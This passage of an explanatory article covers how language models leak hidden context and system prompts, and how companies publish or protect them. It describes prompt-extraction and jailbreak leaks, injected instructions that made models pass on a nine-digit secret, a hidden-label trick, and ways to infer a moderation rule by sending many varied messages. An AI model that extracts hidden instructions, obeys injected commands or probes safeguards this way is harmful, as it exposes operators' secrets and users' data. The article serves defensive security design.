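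The two studies compared instructions against different baselines, which may explain why their results seem to disagree. In the stories, telling a model not to reveal the word reduced the leak on most models compared with giving no instruction. A model told only "your word is violin" will probably write about a violin, so almost any instruction helps. Fairoze and colleagues compared stronger instructions with weaker ones, and found that a more emphatic order to protect a number increased the leak.

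Holtzman and West also found more leakage from larger models. The guesser did no better than chance on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters but scored 84% on one with 70 billion. This supports the claim by Fairoze and colleagues that more capable models leak more. Their own evidence for it is weak, because they compared the models' scores on a public leaderboard with how varied the models' numbers were, and the link disappears if either of two particular models is left out.

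No other team appears to have repeated the experiments with numbers. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) mention them only as related work in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, which studies assistants that combine harmless facts from several conversations, such as an appointment date and a booking code, and then state the sensitive conclusion. *Context Inference Attacks Without Jailbreaks* supports the broader finding. It reports that harmless questions can reveal facts about a hidden context, with up to 80% success on models that read images as well as text, and that success rises with more questions. Serpa and colleagues saw avoidance directly in one model, which repeated a list but left out the item that matched its secret.

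The effect varies between models. *The Poisoned Conversation* (2026) tested whether sensitive remarks in a chat affect the pictures a model later draws of something else. One model's pictures showed almost no trace of the remarks, while another's showed a clear trace, especially when the user had mentioned a pregnancy.

In a separate test, Fairoze and colleagues used injected instructions to make two models pass on a nine-digit number from an assistant's files, but the models were following an order to transmit the secret.

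### Making the output independent of the secret

An output filter can reveal a secret value by removing it, just as a database auditor could reveal one by refusing queries. If the filter deletes the secret from every list of random numbers, the calculation for a model that never outputs the secret applies exactly.

Fairoze and colleagues propose training models so that their output is about equally likely whatever the secret is. If the secret is a two-digit number and the model is asked to list random two-digit numbers, it would write the secret about once in a hundred, as often as any other number, so a reader couldn't tell which one is the secret. The proposal conflicts with the usual instruction never to output the secret, and with any test that counts each appearance of it as a leak. Training a model to pass such a test would teach it to avoid the number again.

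Training can reduce how much confidential information models state. The method in *It Takes Two* (2026) cut a small model's inappropriate disclosures on *CIMemories* from about 26% of facts to below 5% over 48 tasks. But a decoder might still detect the facts the trained model leaves out.

The proposed remedy is untested, and its simplest version would not be enough. The first digit of a longer secret leaks even when the whole number rarely appears, and reply length and style also reveal information about the secret. The model's replies would have to stop depending on the secret in all of these ways. Fairoze and colleagues say they don't know how to train a model to do this for free text, because nobody can list every string that might be a secret. They suggest that training on enough different secrets might also protect new ones, but they haven't tried it.

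Short jokes come close to what the remedy requires. When Holtzman and West asked for a joke instead of a story, the guesser did no better than chance. Claude Opus 4.6 told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words and a joke about a library for the other four. But the guesser had no earlier examples of the model's jokes to learn from. If the model always told the same joke for a given word, a decoder trained on such examples could narrow the secret to four words whenever the library joke appeared.

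A service can avoid this problem for random numbers by generating them with ordinary software that has no access to the model's context. It can't do this for a story or an email, because the model has to choose every detail with the secret in its context.

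## Publishing safety rules and keeping secrets out of the prompt, 2023 to 2026

A model can't leak a secret it never receives, and a company loses little when someone extracts a prompt it has already published. In early 2023, Microsoft instructed its Bing chatbot to keep its rules confidential. Since then, some developers have published their prompts, and security guidance is now based on the assumption that outsiders will find out whatever a prompt contains.

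### Which prompts are public

Anthropic has published the system prompts of its Claude.ai website and mobile apps since August 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices. xAI has posted the prompts of its chatbot, Grok, on the code-sharing site GitHub since 2025. It started after two unauthorised changes to Grok's prompt, one of which led the chatbot to make racially charged statements. In late 2025, the institute found no published prompts for the leading models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

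Outsiders can use a published prompt to check a company only if the company uses that same prompt in its product. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages, and xAI blamed a prompt that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison pointed out in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”* that this line was not in the prompts xAI had published. xAI was updating its public copy by hand. In April 2026, Willison called Anthropic the only major AI company to publish the prompts for its chat products.

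OpenAI is more open than Anthropic about its programming agents. Its Codex agent is open source, including the prompts, so anyone can see that OpenAI told GPT-5.5 never to talk about goblins or raccoons unless they are relevant. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude Code's prompt.

OpenAI hasn't always guarded its unpublished prompts. When it added a study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025, Willison asked for the instructions in several ways and got the same text each time. GPT-5's instructions were much harder to extract. Developers who build on GPT-5 can write their own system prompt, but Willison found that the model could also give the date. OpenAI must have supplied it in another, hidden prompt, so developers don't know everything in the context of their own applications.

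### The leaks of 2026

On the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, someone known as Pliny the Liberator posted what was supposedly its complete prompt. The file had 953,659 characters, while the prompt Anthropic published had 31,881, according to *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Pliny had posted a similar file for Fable 5.1 in September. It had about 275,000 characters, compared with about 27,000 in the published prompt, according to 凤凰网's *Fable 5.1遭黑客破解，27万字提示词泄露* (2026).

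The November file is 30 times as long as the published prompt, but most of the difference consists of tool descriptions and manuals:

| Text | Characters |
|---|---|
| Leaked rules on behaviour, memory and safety | about 196,000 |
| Leaked descriptions of 128 tools | about 330,000 |
| Leaked manuals for 44 skills | about 428,000 |
| Published prompt | 31,881 |

The leaked rules alone are about six times as long as the published prompt.

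The two texts may also belong to different products. The article reports that Pliny got the file by breaking into Claude Code. Willison's *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026) notes that Anthropic's published prompts don't cover Claude Code or Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Even the link to Claude Code is uncertain, because the leaked manuals explain how to book a restaurant by telephone and renew a prescription, which suggests a general assistant. The article quotes no confirmation from Anthropic. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reported after an earlier leak in June that Anthropic had not confirmed the Fable 5 file as genuine or complete either.

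There is better evidence that Claude's apps receive more text than Anthropic publishes. The published prompt for Fable 5 mentioned a tool for ending abusive conversations, but the one for Fable 5.1 doesn't. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about the tool, it gave detailed rules for using it and said they came from a separate block of text, one of several that the service adds depending on which features are switched on. The model could have invented this explanation, but the Future of Life Institute also notes that Anthropic's published prompts leave out tool descriptions.

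*Claude Fable 5.1 System Prompt Leak*, an analysis by the security company Penligent, found no evidence that anyone had entered Anthropic's servers or read other users' conversations. According to Penligent, Anthropic publishes prompts itself, so it doesn't count getting Claude to reveal its prompt as a cybersecurity risk.

凤凰网 also describes a small experiment Pliny tried with hidden text. Claude's website attaches a hidden label to each message, and Pliny put the words "I like turtles" inside it. Claude twice replied that the message was blank. When Pliny asked it to guess a favourite animal, it answered "turtle". Claude might have named a turtle anyway, so a single trial is weak evidence. But the result fits the larger experiments in which a model never stated a secret, yet the secret still affected its ordinary answers.

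### A document learned in training

A company can train a model on a safety specification and then leave the document out of the context.

In late November 2025, Richard Weiss, an independent researcher, recovered a long document about Claude's character and values from Claude Opus 4.5. Weiss gave many copies of the model the same opening, had each one continue it, and kept the text that appeared in enough of the continuations. A few days later, Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, confirmed that the text was based on a real document that Anthropic had used in training. She added that such extractions were mostly faithful but not always accurate. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude that covers the same topics.

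The model had learned the document in training, and the text was not in the context when Weiss recovered it, so an operator could not have protected it by removing it from the prompt or filtering what the assistant retrieved. Every copy of the model had learned the same text, so Weiss could compare as many samples as the budget allowed. As with extracted prompts, agreement between samples suggested that the model had not invented the text, but only someone who had seen the original could confirm how accurate the copy was.

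OpenAI has published its specification, the Model Spec, since May 2024, but it doesn't publish ChatGPT's prompt. According to the text quoted by the Future of Life Institute, companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for advanced AI must report the principles a model should follow, how it should rank instructions, which topics it should refuse, and its system prompt. The report goes to the EU's AI Office instead of the public, so a company can comply without showing its rules to potential attackers.

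### Working out a rule from its decisions

A company that keeps its safety specification private still reveals something about it with every refusal. Observers can use each visible decision to eliminate rules that would have led to a different one.

Suppose a moderation system checks 20 yes-or-no features of each message, such as whether it names a chemical or asks for a quantity, and refuses messages with a particular combination. Each feature may be required, forbidden or irrelevant, so there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible rules. An outsider collects decisions on typical messages and looks for a rule that fits them all.

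A candidate rule that is wrong about at least 5% of typical messages has at most a 95% chance of matching one decision, and at most a 0.95⁵⁰⁰ chance, or about 7 in a trillion, of matching 500 independent decisions. Even with 3.5 billion candidates, the chance that any rule this bad matches all 500 is below 3%. So a rule that matches all 500 is very likely to be right about more than 95% of typical messages.

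An adversary who can choose the messages can learn the whole rule from far fewer of them, using one refused message and twenty variations of it. Each variation changes a single feature of the refused message. If a variation gets through, the changed feature is part of the rule.

Real rules are harder to recover. They can depend on a judgment, such as whether someone is "evidently a chemistry teacher", and a model's answer may change when the same message is sent twice. The outsider also has to guess which features matter. As a result, the outsider needs more queries and gets a less exact copy.

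A copy of the rules inferred from a model's decisions can be accurate and still miss the most valuable part. If one message in 1,000 comes from a chemistry teacher, a copy that lacks only the exception for teachers predicts the decision correctly for at least 99.9% of messages, but it is useless to someone looking for that exception. An adversary must first send a message that triggers the exception, and can then remove details one at a time to see which ones matter. Rare exceptions therefore take more queries to find than common rules.

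### What secrecy protects

Anthropic publishes its safety rules but keeps some of their details private. In the prompt for Fable 5, titled *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026) in Russian-language documentation, the company tells Claude to explain child-safety refusals by stating the principle. Claude must not reveal which cues it noticed or where the line is, even in its visible reasoning, because this would teach people how to rephrase the request.

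A bare refusal slows an adversary down because it reveals much less than an explanation, which can give away the rule in one reply. The adversary can still search for the rule's limits by trial and error, but has to send more messages that look suspicious, which gives the operator more chances to notice.

*OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by Invicti, which sells security testing, warns that exposed prompts also make it easier to write instructions that hijack a model, and that tool descriptions show an attacker what the model can do. Penligent compares seeing a prompt to learning which database software a website uses. The knowledge saves an attacker time, though it isn't a weakness in itself.

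A prompt may also be commercially valuable. In February 2025, OpenEvidence, a medical search service for doctors, sued its competitor Pathway Medical in a US federal court, alleging that Pathway had tricked OpenEvidence's model into revealing its system prompt, which OpenEvidence claimed as a trade secret. US law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret, and allows competitors to discover one by reverse engineering. A company whose model reveals its prompt on request may have trouble showing that its measures were reasonable. It is also debatable whether questioning a chatbot counts as reverse engineering, especially if the terms of service forbid it.

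The main argument for publishing is that outsiders can see what a company has told its model to do, and when that changes. Willison compared Anthropic's prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and found a long new section that forbids Claude from reproducing song lyrics. Days earlier, news had broken that two music publishers were suing Anthropic over its use of lyrics in training, and Willison doubts that the timing was a coincidence. He also found that Anthropic had dropped rules against encouraging people to keep talking to Claude, a change that matters to anyone worried about emotional dependence on chatbots.

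Leaked prompts allow some of this scrutiny, but less reliably. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, used a leaked copy to show that Anthropic had removed a general ban on bullet points in reports. A much more important claim comes from 凤凰网, which reports that the leaked Fable 5.2 file describes how Anthropic deliberately weakened the model's ability to optimise software for AI chips. Customers who pay for such work would have good reason to object, but they can't be sure the text is real.

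The new rule on lyrics is another attempt by a company to deal with combined queries. It covers songs that a user pastes in one line at a time, and it requires Claude, after refusing once, to keep refusing narrower or reworded requests. For drawings of protected characters, Claude has to consider the finished picture as a whole. Like query auditing, these rules take earlier requests into account. But the rule on repeated refusals applies only within one conversation, and a user can start a new one.

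Publishing its safety rules also forces a company to choose rules that work even when attackers know them. Cryptographers have followed this principle since 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Anthropic applies a similar idea when it invites security researchers to report ways around Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks. Some of those safeguards, according to Penligent, are separate classifiers that check requests, so knowing the prompt doesn't disable them.

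Kerckhoffs's principle applies only partly to safety rules. A good cipher relies on a secret random key, which its owner can replace after a leak. A rule that makes an exception for chemistry teachers has no key, and hiding the exception again won't help once impostors know about it. To make the rule safe to publish, the operator has to require something an impostor can't easily produce, such as a school login.

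### OWASP's change of category

OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. The 2025 edition ranked System Prompt Leakage seventh. According to Penligent, that edition advised developers not to treat a system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control.

OWASP (2026) renamed the category Hidden Context Exposure and moved it to eighth place in the edition released on 3 August 2026. The category now covers everything in the context that users aren't meant to see, including retrieved policies and tool descriptions. In the new text, as quoted by Invicti, OWASP advises developers to assume that hidden context "is discoverable" and that nothing in it is secret.

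The category also includes hidden context that an attacker has inferred or reconstructed rather than copied, according to *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a summary by the training company SecureFlag. By that definition, a customer who works out the bicycle shop's refund limit from a series of decisions has exposed it, even though no reply contained the number 40.

Exposing the context may be harmless if it contains only instructions about tone, but critical if it contains a password or if the application relies on its secrecy to control what users can do. An SC Media article produced with OWASP reports advice to keep passwords and access tokens out of the context and never to rely on hidden text alone to enforce permissions. SecureFlag also recommends rate limits, but only to slow attackers down and give the operator time to notice them.

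OWASP bases three quarters of its ranking on a vote among practitioners and the rest on 7,714 recorded incidents. Reconstruction through harmless questions may be especially rare in such records, because victims have little reason to notice it.

### A refund assistant without the secret

The bicycle shop can follow this advice by moving the refund limit out of the prompt and into an ordinary program. The model still talks to the customer, but the program makes the decision:

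1. A logged-in customer asks for 30 euros back because the frame arrived scratched.
2. The model sends the program the order number and the amount.
3. The program checks that the order belongs to the customer and has no earlier refund request. It then compares the amount with the limit.
4. The program returns "approved" or "a manager will reply", and the model passes this on in a friendly sentence.

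The model never receives the number 40, so asking for its instructions in French or YAML can't reveal the number. If an attacker persuades the model to ask for 500 euros, the program still sends the request to a manager.

The program has to get the customer's identity from the login system, not from the model. In Penligent's example, a short function checks whether a user has permission to delete accounts before it deletes one. That check would be useless if the model supplied the user's name, because an attacker could get the model to supply an administrator's name instead. SecureFlag describes a similar weakness in a prompt that sends customers with the code GOLD_42A to a premium service. Anyone who extracts the prompt can claim to have that code, whereas a program could look up each customer's status in the shop's records.

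Passwords for other services belong in the program too. The travel planner that leaked the key to its paid map service could have kept that key from the model. The model would have sent an address to a program, which would have added the key, called the service and returned the route.

The shop also has to keep the limit out of everything the program sends to the model. An error message such as "amount exceeds 40 euros" or a tool description that mentions the maximum would put the limit back into the context.

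This design doesn't hide the limit completely, because the program's decisions still depend on it. But the program can restrict questions in a way that a model can't, by accepting only one request per order. Finding the limit then takes about seven real purchases instead of seven messages. Customers who share their results can still find the limit, but each purchase costs money and leaves a record.

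If the shop decides that a secret limit isn't worth this trouble, it could publish a fixed refund for each kind of damage and require a photograph. Knowing the amounts would then not help a customer whose bicycle is undamaged.

Ordinary programs can't enforce rules that require judgement about language. A program can compare two numbers, but it can't tell whether an explanation of dangerous cleaning products gives too much detail. A model has to make that decision, and users can test the rule by rewording their questions.
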